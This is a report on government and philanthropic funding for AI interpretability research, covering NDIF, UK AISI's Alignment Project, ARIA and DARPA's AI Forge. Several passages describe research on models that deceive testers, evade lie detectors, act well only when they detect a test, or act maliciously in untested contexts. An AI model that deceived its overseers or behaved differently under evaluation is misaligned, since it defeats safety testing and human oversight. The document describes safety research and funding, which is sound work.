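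Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, even though much better open models came out during that period. In 2019–2020, the median open model released was 2.7 times the size of the median model in the research papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times the size.

These figures show that interpretability research lagged behind the models people were using, but not that a lack of hardware was the main reason. A researcher may choose a small model because it is easier to understand, or because earlier papers studied it and the results will be comparable. Some researchers could also have moved to better models without NDIF, because some models that fit on a single GPU, including Llama 3.1 8B, scored well above 40%. The papers also came from the references of one review, and some missing MMLU scores were estimated from models of similar size.

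Hardware is a more convincing explanation for the largest models, which need more memory than most university groups have. Repeating the survey would be a good test of NDIF, since it would show whether more papers now study models with over 100 billion weights. *NDIF*, a conference poster by the Northeastern team, still relies on the 184-paper survey to argue that researchers need the service.

### Who uses it, and for what?

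NDIF hosts models of very different sizes. The table shows four from the copy of its home page, with the memory their weights would need at 2 bytes each. "Hot" presumably means loaded and ready, and "warm" means that NDIF can presumably load the model fairly quickly on request.

| Model | Weights | Memory for weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | Hot |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | Hot |
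| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | Warm |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | Warm |

Neither of the two largest models, which most universities can't run, was permanently ready, probably because of limited memory. An H200 has 141 GB, according to Stanford Sherlock's *Introducing SH4_G8TF64.1, now with 8x H200 GPUs*, so NDIF's eight have 1,128 GB in total. The largest Llama would fit, leaving about 318 GB for activations and users' experiments. DeepSeek R1 would not fit at 2 bytes per weight, although DeepSeek released it in a more compact format that needs roughly half as much memory. Even in that format, the H200 machine could not hold both models at once.

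The service also covers other kinds of model. According to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, these include OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and an image generator called FLUX.1-Schnell, and users can request models that are not already running. They can request checkpoints, for example, which are copies saved partway through training and useful for studying how a model learns.

NDIF's own figures suggest an active research community. Its home page lists more than 110 published papers using NDIF or NNsight and more than 1,200 members of its online discussion group, while *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* claims over 100 universities and laboratories and over 1,000 research citations. But these figures don't measure how much people use the NSF-funded computers. NNsight is free to download and works on a researcher's own GPUs, so a paper can count towards the total without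 using NDIF's hardware, and a citation may be only a passing mention. The number of experiments on the 405-billion-weight Llama would better measure whether the service is doing what the NSF paid for.

The Northeastern poster mentions research on how language models represent the same concept in different languages, how they reason about other people's beliefs and how they process sentences. It also presents the models as a substitute for brains in some experiments, because researchers can record or switch off any part of a model. Few of these studies would appeal to a funder like Schmidt Sciences, whose 2026 interpretability call required a link to deception. NDIF can support these studies at little extra cost because the models are already running.

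Two newer tools make the service easier to use. Workbench runs in a web browser and lets people run experiments without writing code, which should help with teaching. NNterp saves people who do write code the tedious work of handling the different names developers give to the same parts of different models. For example, GPT-2's layers are under "transformer.h", but Llama's are under "model.layers". NNterp gives these parts the same names across more than 50 model variants, so the same code can work on all of them (Dumas, 2025, *nnterp*).

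When NNterp loads a model, it also checks that the model behaves as expected. Dumas cites an update to a popular software library that changed the format in which some models returned their activations. This caused errors in many interpretability experiments without any warning, and Dumas reports that NNterp's checks detected the change on the first day. In November 2025 he was still exploring how to make the tool work with NDIF's remote computers, but the Northeastern team's poster now lists it as one of NDIF's three core tools. Dumas worked at a French university and at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, so NDIF has benefited from work outside the NSF-funded team.

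### The European version

According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, anyone can use NDIF's software for free, but the NSF-funded computers are for researchers and students who have an American affiliation or collaborator. NDIF's *Get Started* describes all of the models as "open for public use", which seems to conflict with this restriction. Researchers with neither an American affiliation nor an American collaborator should probably assume that the stricter rule applies.

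In *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) describe an attempt to build a European equivalent. They installed NDIF's software on eight 48 GB GPUs at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany, with help from the NDIF team, and ran a trial from 12 May to 25 June 2025. They chose 16 researchers from 29 applicants. Requests rose from a handful in the early weeks to over 700 on one day in late June. Participants rated ease of use 4.2 out of 5 on average.

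The trial also revealed practical problems that the speed tests in the NDIF paper did not cover. Models sometimes froze, some crashed when spread across several GPUs, and users had to wait a long time to download activations. Users can avoid some of that wait by doing their analysis on the server, since they may then need to download only a single number instead of a very large file containing every activation from every layer.

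Memory was the tightest constraint, because each GPU could serve only one model. GPT-2 small took up a whole 48 GB GPU, though its weights need only about a quarter of a gigabyte. The three main models in the trial used all eight GPUs, which had 384 GB of memory in total, but their weights would need only about 157 GB at 2 bytes per weight. Experiments need some of the remaining memory, but much of it was probably wasted.

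The team also ran the software successfully on a supercomputer at another German university. But supercomputing centers allocate machines for fixed periods, and a shared service has to stay on. A government that wants its own NDIF therefore has to set some machines aside, as NDIF does on Delta, rather than rely on spare time on its existing supercomputers.

### Closed models, and what happens after 2028

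NDIF can't offer access to the internals of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because their developers have not released the weights. So if the most capable closed models have abilities or faults that open models lack, researchers outside the companies can't look for the causes. They can study similar behaviour in open models, but they can't confirm that the closed ones work the same way.

The system could in principle run closed models without releasing their weights. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024), a memo from July 2024, proposed a network of several providers, some with extra security for closed models. Researchers would send their experiments to the provider and never hold the weights. To prevent theft, the provider would limit how much data could leave the system. Most experiments need to return little data, so a tight limit would not hinder them much.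 But all the users together would need months or years to copy a model with a trillion weights, and Bau argued that a vigilant provider would notice.

A company would still have reasons to refuse. Activations can reveal something about how a model works even if nobody copies the weights, and outsiders might find faults that the company would rather find first. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encouraged companies to adopt the approach, but NDIF still offers only open models.

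The NSF award ends on 30 April 2028, and neither the NSF nor Northeastern appears to have announced any funding for the service after that date. Without new funding, anyone could still download and run the code, but university researchers would again have to find their own hardware for the largest models. Bau's memo describes the current service as a pilot for later commercial or regulatory versions, in which the same technical standards could support safety audits of AI systems, but it doesn't identify anyone who would pay for those versions.

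## What interpretability work does the British government fund?

The British government funds interpretability as a small part of its work on AI safety. UK AISI has run three grant schemes, the largest of which, the Alignment Project, covers interpretability as well as economics, learning theory and cognitive science. A separate agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has a £59 million programme that aims for mathematical proof of safety and mostly doesn't try to explain how neural networks work internally.

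### The two smaller schemes

The Systemic AI Safety Grants, UK AISI's first scheme, aim to protect the institutions and infrastructure that use AI, such as hospitals, banks and transport, so a project could qualify without examining a model. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, chosen from more than 300 applications. Over 150 outside reviewers narrowed these to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and UK AISI made the final choice.

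The winners included projects on AI in judicial decisions, the privacy risks of smart wearable devices, and disinformation during security incidents. None of the 20 titles mentions interpretability. Some of the projects may still involve studying a model's internals, but given the scheme's purpose, that probably isn't a large part of the work. The scheme's grants can't have totalled more than £4 million.

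The Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025 and offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project to universities and non-profits in Britain and abroad. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, it concentrates on four security challenges, but applicants could also propose other topics within the institute's remit. Interpretability projects could fit. For instance, attackers often write prompts to get around a model's safeguards, and a detector that reads activations might catch an attempt that looks harmless as text. *Grants* doesn't name any winners, so this report counts the fund only as a possible source of interpretability money.

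Applicants have to propose research that would not happen without the grant. UK AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, once the researchers have reported on their milestones. A new non-profit may struggle to cover a month's salaries while it waits, which a large university can do easily.

### How the Alignment Project chose its grants

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* gave applicants a choice of two problems: how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try to, and how to build systems that don't try. Interpretability could contribute to either, but applicants had to justify it by its use for safety.

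According to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, researchers had six weeks to submit a short expression of interest, and UK AISI allowed itself one week to sort them. Applicants who passed this stage then spent four weeks developing a full proposal with a "research sponsor" from the institute.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The first sift eliminated all but 101 of them, and if the institute kept to its timetable, it assessed over 100 applications a day at that stage. It funded 60 projects, which was about 7.5% of all applications and nearly 60% of those shortlisted.

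The 60 projects are spread over eight countries. Most grants were meant to be between £50,000 and £1 million. When UK AISI announced the awards in February 2026, it said that £27 million was available in total. It later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it had awarded more than £27 million in the first round, which averages around £450,000 per project.

The project provides some of its support as computing credits. Cloud credits pay for rented GPUs, on which a team can run an open-weight model and record its activations. API credits pay for using commercial models over the internet, but they are of little use for examining a model's internals.

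### Who paid for it?

Only part of the £27 million is British public money. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives a figure for only one partner, OpenAI. The table lists the contributions that the partners or the press have described.

| Partner | Contribution |
|---|---|
| UK AISI | Runs the fund and provides expert advice to researchers |
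| OpenAI | £5.6 million ($7.5 million) |
| Amazon Web Services | Free cloud credits |
| Anthropic | Computing resources |
| CIFAR (Canada) | $165,000 per selected project, plus computing |
| Microsoft | Support of an unstated amount |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | Helps to administer OpenAI's grant |

Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) describes Amazon's credits, and Transformer reported Anthropic's. The Canadian contribution looks small. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reports that four Canadian researchers received funding through CIFAR. If each has one project, CIFAR's cash contribution would total $660,000.

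The remaining partners include Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Two other partners, ARIA and UK Research and Innovation (the main public funder of British research), spend British public money, as does UK AISI. The taxpayer's share cannot be calculated without knowing how much each of them contributed. It is also unclear whether the £27 million includes the value of the computing credits.

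The total rose by £12 million between the launch and the awards. OpenAI supplied nearly half of that increase, so a company that builds AI models was paying for about a fifth of a government fund for research on the dangers of such models. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI said that its money would not affect the choice of projects and would only allow the fund to support more of them. That is plausible, since UK AISI had stopped taking applications five months earlier and had shortlisted more projects than it funded. But one of the fund's expert advisers, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board, and UK AISI gives the advisers a role in guiding the fund's research focus. There is no evidence that this changed any award, but the fund's independence from the companies depends on its procedures as well as its sources of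 money.

### What the research agenda asks for

UK AISI published a long list of research questions for applicants to The Alignment Project, arranged roughly from the most theoretical to the most practical. It explained in the introduction that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought AI safety researchers underrated. The interpretability section has four topics, and nearly all of its questions are about detecting or preventing bad behaviour.

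The first topic is lie detection. The simplest detector is a linear probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. For an activation *h*, the probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

s = w · h + b

probability of a lie = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Researchers collect activations from statements they know to be honest or dishonest, then adjust the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the probe separates the two groups.

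It is hard to tell what the probe has learned. A model that plays a flat-earther in a story produces false statements without trying to deceive anyone, so a probe trained on false statements may detect falsehood and miss deception. UK AISI asks whether researchers can separate an intention to deceive from the model's representation of what is true. Similarly, a probe meant to detect what the model itself "believes" may instead detect the model's representation of what the user believes.

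Training a model against the detector creates another problem. It might make the model honest, but it might also teach the model to lie in ways the detector misses, and either would lower the detector's score. This can also happen by accident, for instance if the detector's verdicts leak into the training data. UK AISI therefore asks whether there are "universal lying mechanisms", internal processes that any advanced system would have to use to deceive. A detector aimed at such mechanisms would be hard to evade, even for a model trained against it. If no such mechanisms exist, a lie detector that works on today's models may fail on later ones without any obvious sign.

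The agenda also makes the more practical suggestion of combining probes with interrogation. An investigator could ask the model about a specific claim and read its activations while it answers. The question determines which claim the investigator is testing, and the activations might reveal deception even if the answer is convincing.

The second topic is whether current methods will work on future models. Much recent research, including the work by Anthropic that led to the Dallas experiment, relies on breaking activations down into features. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions (d₁, d₂ and so on) and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

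h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here f₁ is the strength of the first feature, and most of the strengths should be zero. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt activation plus a penalty, λ(f₁ + f₂ + …), that discourages the use of many features at once.

UK AISI points out that this penalty can leave "holes" in a feature. In a made-up example, one feature stands for "animal" and another for "dog", and their directions have length 1 and are at right angles. When the text mentions a dog, both features should be active with a strength of 1, which gives a penalty of 2λ. But the autoencoder can rebuild exactly the same activation with a single "dog" feature that points halfway between the two directions. That feature needs a strength of √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. The autoencoder then has an "animal" feature that responds to cats and horses but not to dogs. Such a hole would matter a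 great deal if it made a "deception" feature miss one particular kind of deception.

The institute also wants cheaper ways to get the same results, and tests on systems that are better than people at something, such as chess programs and models of biology. These systems may use concepts that no human has, so testing on them could show whether the methods depend on researchers recognising what they find. Another question is how to interpret models that reason in activations instead of words. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the words that activate it, which won't work for reasoning steps that contain no words.

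The third topic is changing a model's behaviour from the inside. A typical method is steering, which adds a chosen direction *v* to an activation while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative value reverses its direction. In 2025, UK AISI judged that no method of this kind had yet proved reliable. It was still interested, largely because steering could improve safety tests. Some models have had their safety training removed so that testers can measure their most dangerous abilities, for instance in chemistry or biology, but these models may still refuse some requests. Steering might prevent the remaining refusals. It might also stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

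The last topic, "eliciting bad contexts", came from inside the institute, where Geoffrey Irving, then its chief scientist, and colleagues had described the problem. A bad context is a situation in which a model would act maliciously, and a model could pass every test because nobody thought to try the right one. Researchers hope the model's internals contain enough information to construct such a context. They might find a direction associated with malicious behaviour, search for a prompt that activates it strongly, and then use such prompts in training. This search could easily produce a prompt that no real user would write, so UK AISI asks for methods that keep the rest of the prompt's meaning intact.

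Most of these questions are about models that deceive their testers, a natural concern for an institute that tests models. They largely exclude the studies of language and human cognition that NDIF supports.

### How many of the 60 projects study model internals?

A funder's agenda describes work it would fund, so its awards are needed to identify what it has funded. A fair rule is to count a project as interpretability work if its plan includes examining or altering a trained model's weights or activations to explain or control the model's behaviour. This includes work on probes and steering, but excludes projects that only design a new kind of model, study a model's answers or develop mathematical theory.

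Six of the 60 projects can be classified from descriptions by UK AISI and two host institutions, and one of those six meets the rule.

| Project | Main method | Counts? |
|---|---|---|
| ELLIS Institute Tübingen, test awareness | Probes, steering and specially trained models | Yes |
| LawZero, Scientist AI | A new design in which one component checks another | No |
| Bergemann and Morris, rules and incentives for AI | Economic theory | No |
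| Silverstein and Ganguli, predictable training | A new training algorithm | No |
| Van Roy, a model of misalignment | Mathematical theory | No |
| Duchi and colleagues, (Mis)aligned Preferences | Study of the data needed to learn human preferences | No |

The confirmed count is therefore at least one. It shouldn't be scaled up to ten out of 60, because UK AISI picked three of the six to show the portfolio's variety, and the other three come from institutions that publicised their own grants. A full count would require going through the institute's list of awardees and finding out what each team plans to do.

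The project that does count as interpretability research studies how models detect that someone is testing them. ELLIS Institute (2026) reports that the grant will pay five researchers to work on it full time for two years, under Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, safety test results, including UK AISI's own, are misleading.

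The institute in Tübingen has promised open-source benchmarks, probing methods and steering code. A simple steering experiment would start with two sets of prompts, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use. The researchers would average the model's activations for each set and subtract one average from the other to get a direction for test awareness. They could then steer the model away from that direction during a test and see whether it behaves worse. If it does, its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test.

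The team will also produce "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a particular fault. Nobody knows for certain whether an ordinary model is aware of being tested, but with a model organism researchers know the answer in advance, so they can check whether a probe finds it. However, a fault put there on purpose may be easier to find than one that developed by itself.

This grant follows the agenda closely. UK AISI had already cited earlier work by Abdelnabi on altering a model's awareness of being tested, and by Geiping on models that reason without words. It seems to have sought out researchers already working on the problems it cared about.

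Two of the other projects show where the boundary lies. LawZero, the non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language, so that people can follow the reasoning. This is meant to make AI easier to understand, and a broader definition of interpretability might include it. But a written explanation can differ from the computation that produced it, and LawZero's approach depends on a new design, whereas interpretability researchers usually try to understand models that already exist. (Bengio is also on the fund's advisory board.)

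Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are developing a training method with a known probability distribution over the solutions it reaches. Standard training adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce its errors, and it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions it will reach. If the new method works at a useful scale, developers might be able to steer training towards safer solutions and have less need to inspect the finished model. In some ways this is an alternative to interpretability, although knowing which solutions are safer would probably require some interpretability work.

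The two remaining Stanford projects, described in Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, are even further from interpretability. Ben Van Roy is building a general mathematical account of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. John Duchi's team is studying what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

### The institute's own researchers, and the missing second round

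UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, large computing resources and priority access to leading models, so it could do interpretability research that few universities can. Most of the work it promotes, however, studies how models behave. In October 2026, its featured research included a large study of how chatbots persuade people and a comparison of open and closed models on cyber tasks.

The comparison tested only behaviour, but it matters for interpretability because outsiders can study the internals of open-weight models. The institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The gap may be wider for the deceptive behaviour that most interests the institute.

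UK AISI contributed its researchers' time as well as money to the Alignment Project. The researchers wrote the agenda, helped applicants improve their proposals and advised the successful ones. The project therefore depended on a small team, much of which has since left. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the institute's alignment team had joined with the startup Timaeus to form Resolution, on the grounds that alignment research was "not on track". Irving now leads Resolution, which was first called Sequent. Timaeus applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to how models develop during training. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

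The second round of grants has not happened. The government said in February 2026 that it would open in the summer, and UK AISI told applicants the same in March. By August the institute had closed applications and said it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. One obvious explanation is that the people who ran the first round had left, but a shortage of money or a change in priorities could also explain it.

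Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is worth about £119 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its donation, more than four times the Alignment Project's entire first round. The government had assembled a team that was good at choosing and supervising this research, and a philanthropic funder is now paying for that team's next project. Researchers with two-year grants from the first round should still get their money, but they may have lost some of the people advising them.

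### ARIA's bet on mathematical proof

ARIA is a public agency that funds ambitious, risky research, roughly on the model of DARPA. Its Safeguarded AI programme is more than twice the size of the Alignment Project and takes a very different approach to safety. ARIA's researchers want to prove that a system will stay within safe limits, which doesn't require knowing what a particular neuron represents.

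ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the parts such a proof needs. A "world model" is a mathematical description of the environment where the AI will operate. A specification defines what counts as safe, often as a probability. The controller is the neural network that makes the decisions. A proof certificate is an argument that the controller will meet the specification in that world model, and a computer can check it quickly.

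Imagine an AI that controls the cooling in a chemical plant. The world model describes how the temperature responds to the valves, and the specification requires the chance of overheating to be below one in a thousand. One way of proving this is a supermartingale certificate, which is the subject of a project that ARIA funds at the University of Birmingham. In the basic version, the researchers look for a function *V* that gives every state of the plant a score, with three properties:

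- V is never negative
- V is at least 1 in every state where the plant is overheating
- on average, V does not rise from one moment to the next, so E[V(next state)] ≤ V(current state).

If they find one, the probability that the plant ever overheats is at most the starting value of V. The same reasoning applies to a gambler who starts with £1 and plays games that are never in their favour. Their expected wealth can't grow, so their chance of ever reaching £1,000 is at most one in a thousand. Likewise, a plant that starts with V = 0.001 has at most a one in a thousand chance of overheating.

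To check the third property, a computer may have to use the network's weights to work out limits on what the controller could do. That involves the model's internals in a narrow sense, but it doesn't explain why the network behaves as it does. None of the theory projects that ARIA lists has a title about explaining trained networks. These projects draw heavily on category theory, probability and formal logic, and none would obviously count as interpretability under the rule used for the Alignment Project.

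A proof is much stronger than the evidence a probe can provide, because it covers situations that nobody has tested. But if a pump can fail in a way that the world model leaves out, the proof guarantees nothing about that failure. ARIA's answer is to "over-approximate", which means building a world model that allows for everything the real system could do and more. Any guarantee that holds for this larger set of possibilities also holds for the real ones. However, an overly cautious model may make it impossible to prove that anything is safe.

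This seems feasible for a chemical plant, because engineers understand its physics. It is much harder for a chatbot that talks to millions of people, because no one has a mathematical model of how those people will respond or an agreed definition of harmful advice. Interpretability has the advantage for chatbots, since researchers can examine a language model without first describing the world it works in. The choice between the two approaches depends largely on which systems a government is most worried about.

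The programme's current aims fit that division. ARIA now describes Safeguarded AI as using groups of AI agents to model and verify critical computer systems and infrastructure. The emphasis appears to have moved from proving that an AI is safe to using AI to prove that other systems are safe, although the description of the programme's theory work still refers to verifying AI systems themselves. By September 2026, at least seven of the theory projects had closed and at least eleven were still active. The closures may only mean that those grants had reached their planned end. The programme was still accepting applications under a cybersecurity track.

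## What is the US government's AI Forge programme paying for?

AI Forge is a US government programme that will pay universities for one-year projects on understanding, controlling and protecting AI systems. DARPA and the NSF run it in collaboration with US CAISI. Interpretability is one of its main research areas, but DARPA uses the word broadly. Two of the five interpretability problems on its first list don't require examining a model's internals. In late August 2026 the programme's website listed no active projects.

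### From the AI Action Plan to 15 challenges

The programme began with a recommendation in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. The White House argued that AI is hard to use where lives are at stake because developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It called for DARPA to lead a technology programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, working with US CAISI and the NSF.

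In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop with eight companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. Chief AI officers from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies also took part. The workshop led to DARPA's *AI Forge*, a report that sets out 15 research challenges, five in each of the three areas. DARPA published it on 1 June 2026 with a request for information asking universities what they could contribute. The request offered no money, but DARPA received nearly 130 responses.

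DARPA justifies spending public money on these problems by arguing that they have no immediate commercial payoff, so companies neglect them. A company can tolerate a chatbot that occasionally gives an inexplicable answer, but a military commander may have to justify acting on one. However, the same companies helped choose the problems. They are well placed to know what they neglect, but they also stand to gain if universities do research that the companies would otherwise have paid for. DARPA promotes the programme to them partly as a way to draw on the best university researchers.

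### How a university wins a project

Universities, AI companies and government agencies all belong to the AI Forge forum. A nonprofit called Riverside Research administers it, and GovSignals, a software company, runs its website. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the process works like this:

1. A university submits a five-page abstract that addresses one of the challenges.
2. Riverside Research passes the abstracts to the programme's governing council, which chooses teams for a Pitch Day.
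3. The teams present their projects, and the council picks the winners.
4. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.
5. Each team works for 12 months and demonstrates its results to the council.

Matthew Marge, who manages the programme at DARPA, described the forum's structure in a 2026 conference talk, *Frontier AI for National Security*. DARPA leads the governing council and the NSF co-leads it. The AI companies sit on a scientific advisory board. They appear to supply computing and credits for using their models in exchange for early access to software and a pool of possible recruits. A second board represents the national security agencies, which contribute problems and data.

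AI Forge funding is closer to a defence contract than to an ordinary NSF grant, because the government sets the problems. The forum nevertheless expects universities to release their work under a permissive open-source licence, which lets anyone reuse it, including the AI companies. Projects must also qualify as fundamental research, which in American policy means research whose results scientists would normally publish.

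A university can submit only one abstract in each cycle, so at a place like MIT or Berkeley, an interpretability group may have to compete with colleagues in computer security before DARPA sees either proposal. Researchers can partly get around the limit by joining another university's bid.

The website lists 129 participating institutions. They include all seven universities that led teams in DARPA's XAI programme, as well as Northeastern, which runs NDIF. Stanford and Princeton are not on the list. Being listed doesn't mean a university has applied for a project, let alone won one.

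The project leader must be an American citizen or permanent resident and spend at least a fifth of their working time on the project. Foreign researchers can fill other roles, but they need government approval before the pitch stage. Many machine-learning researchers at American universities come from abroad, so these rules could slow or weaken some teams.

Access to models may be a bigger problem for interpretability. In the first cycle, the forum offers cloud computing, and applicants estimate how much computing time or model credit they need. As with the Alignment Project's credits, a team that wants to record activations would have to use an open-weight model unless a company agreed to give it deeper access. DARPA has promised universities access to frontier models, but not to their weights.

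### What does the $40 million cover?

In October 2026, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) listed "AI Forge ($40 million)" among the first areas of interest under a new agreement with the NSF. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer republished the announcement. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE's Genesis Mission* dates it to 8 October and also describes AI Forge as a $40 million initiative.

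The department did not say what period the $40 million covers, how much of it each agency will pay or how much will go to interpretability. It is also unclear whether the $40 million includes the cost of running the forum or the value of computing. The department did give both a sum and a fiscal year for a network of remotely operated laboratories under the same agreement.

In its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA expected "several" projects per year, each lasting up to a year and costing between $750,000 and $3 million "or higher". The forum then capped budgets in the first cycle at $1.5 million. That has to cover salaries, student stipends, travel and the university's overheads, but not computing. A university that adds 50% to its direct costs for overheads would have $1 million left for the research itself.

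The full $40 million would pay for 26 projects at the cap. If "several" means five to ten a year, the money would last roughly three to five years. An equal split between the three research areas would give interpretability about $13 million. These figures are not estimates of DARPA's plans, but they suggest that AI Forge is a modest programme by the standards of defence research.

The annual funding for each team is not far below what DARPA paid for XAI, where Charles River Analytics' contract averaged about $2 million a year. The main difference is that an AI Forge team has money for only one year. A professor would struggle to recruit a doctoral student for a project that ends before the student has learned the methods, so groups that already have trained staff will have an advantage. DARPA evidently wants to move quickly, since it asked universities whether they had ever signed a government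 subcontract within 30 days of being selected and, if not, what had delayed them.

The forum had closed its first cycle by late August, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. At that time, the forum's website gave no date for the first Pitch Day and named no winners. The website may have been out of date, and the forum may have made awards since. The forum expects to invite new proposals about every six months, so universities that missed the first cycle or were turned down can apply in a later one.

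### Five challenges under one label

DARPA defines interpretability as "making the behavior, decisions, and impacts of AI systems understandable to humans". It aims for "operational interpretability", meaning methods that researchers have tested on realistic tasks and that help people oversee AI systems during real missions. This covers much more than the study of neurons and activations. The hypothetical examples below show the kind of work that a challenge could involve.

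The first challenge is to identify what inside a model causes its decisions and use this to predict its behaviour. Suppose a model that sorts satellite images labels a lorry as a missile launcher. A heatmap might show only that the model responded to the vehicle, which the operator would already have assumed. In a causal study, researchers would suppress the model's internal features one at a time, much as Anthropic's team suppressed the Texas features, until the label changed. If the feature responsible represented long shadows, they could predict that the model would mislabel other lorries photographed early in the morning, then test that prediction on new images.

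DARPA wants operators to be able to rely on predictions like this, which is a demanding goal given how often Anthropic's own method failed. DARPA also suggests applying the same tools to models trained on scientific data, in the hope of finding ideas that scientists have not had. Of the five challenges, this one is the closest to mechanistic interpretability. It is also the hardest to call commercially neglected, because Anthropic and Goodfire already pay for similar research.

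The second challenge deals with failures that appear only after many steps, and DARPA asks for methods that work without access to the model's internals. For example, an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps) might be ordering aircraft parts and order the wrong valve on day 20. Investigators suspect a misleading email from a supplier on day 3, so they restart the agent from its day 3 records and run it 100 times with the original email and 100 times with a corrected version. If it orders the wrong valve in 80 of the first 100 runs and 10 of the second, the misleading email raised the chance of failure by about 70 percentage points.

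The method resembles activation patching, except that the investigators change an input instead of an activation, so they could use it on a closed model. They would learn which event caused the failure but not why the model was so easily misled. They would also need records complete enough to restart the agent, which may be why DARPA wants tools that keep a verifiable history of everything an AI system does.

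The third challenge is to automate interpretability, because specialists can't examine every model by hand. DARPA wants software that works on text, images, sound and other sensor data, and that produces explanations suited to each user's job. If a sonar system reported a submarine, for example, the operator might learn that the engine noise matched a known type, while an engineer might see which of the model's internal features were active.

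An automatic explanation can be fluent but wrong, so DARPA wants the software to check its explanations continuously. In the sonar example, the software could remove the engine noise from the recording and run the model again. If the model still detected a submarine, the noise was not essential to its decision, and the explanation would be incomplete at best.

The fourth challenge is to explain the behaviour of an entire agent, including its goals, plans, tools and memory. Suppose an agent that schedules helicopter maintenance cancels a training flight. It may have misunderstood its goal or made a poor plan. It may have wrongly had access to a booking tool. Or an old note in its memory may have listed the flight as optional. Each of these faults needs a different repair, so the explanation has to identify which one caused the mistake.

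Researchers could test the last explanation by correcting the note and repeating the run. They could also read the model's activations to see whether it represented the flight as optional. DARPA also suggests looking for behavioural "fingerprints", which are patterns that identify a common type of failure or link it to a particular part of the training. This challenge could therefore attract both teams that study model internals and teams that study only records of what agents do.

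The fifth challenge is to check scientific results from AI systems with more expertise than the people reviewing the results. An AI system might propose an alloy that nobody has made and predict that it will be unusually strong. Reviewers could rerun the simulations and use a second AI system to look for mistakes, but they would need to know how reliable the second system is. They could test it on results with planted errors.

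Suppose the checker catches 90% of flawed results and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. If 200 of 1,000 results are flawed, it will approve 20 of those and 760 of the 800 sound ones, so about 2.6% of the results it approves (20 of 780) will be wrong. That would help a laboratory decide whether to make the alloys, but it wouldn't explain how the first system produced them.

The rule applied to the Alignment Project counts a project as interpretability only if it plans to examine or alter a model's weights or activations. Under that rule, projects on the first challenge would nearly always qualify, those on long-running failures and on checking scientific results generally would not, and those on the remaining two challenges might or might not. Counting everything DARPA funds under this label would therefore overstate its support for research on model internals. AI Forge's other two research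 areas aim to keep AI systems within limits set by their operators and to keep them working under attack. These areas could also fund some interpretability research, since DARPA suggests activation steering as one means of control.

### The second list

DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months, and the second list is much shorter than the first. The table compares the first report with the headings in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*.

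| Research area | Challenges in cycle 1 | Challenges in cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 | 2 |
| Control | 5 | 3 |
| Adversarial robustness | 5 | 2 |
| Assurance | None | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 9 |

The two remaining interpretability challenges are to predict emerging failures and to establish their causes. A team could pursue either by examining activations or by analysing an agent's records, so it is unclear from the headings whether DARPA now puts more or less emphasis on model internals. Checking AI-generated science has moved to the new assurance area, where it fits better.

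Interpretability's share of the challenges has fallen from a third to two-ninths. If the money followed those proportions, its part of $40 million would fall from about $13 million to about $9 million. But the council chooses individual projects, so a strong set of interpretability proposals could easily win more than $9 million. GovSignals promised to publish the next schedule on 23 October.

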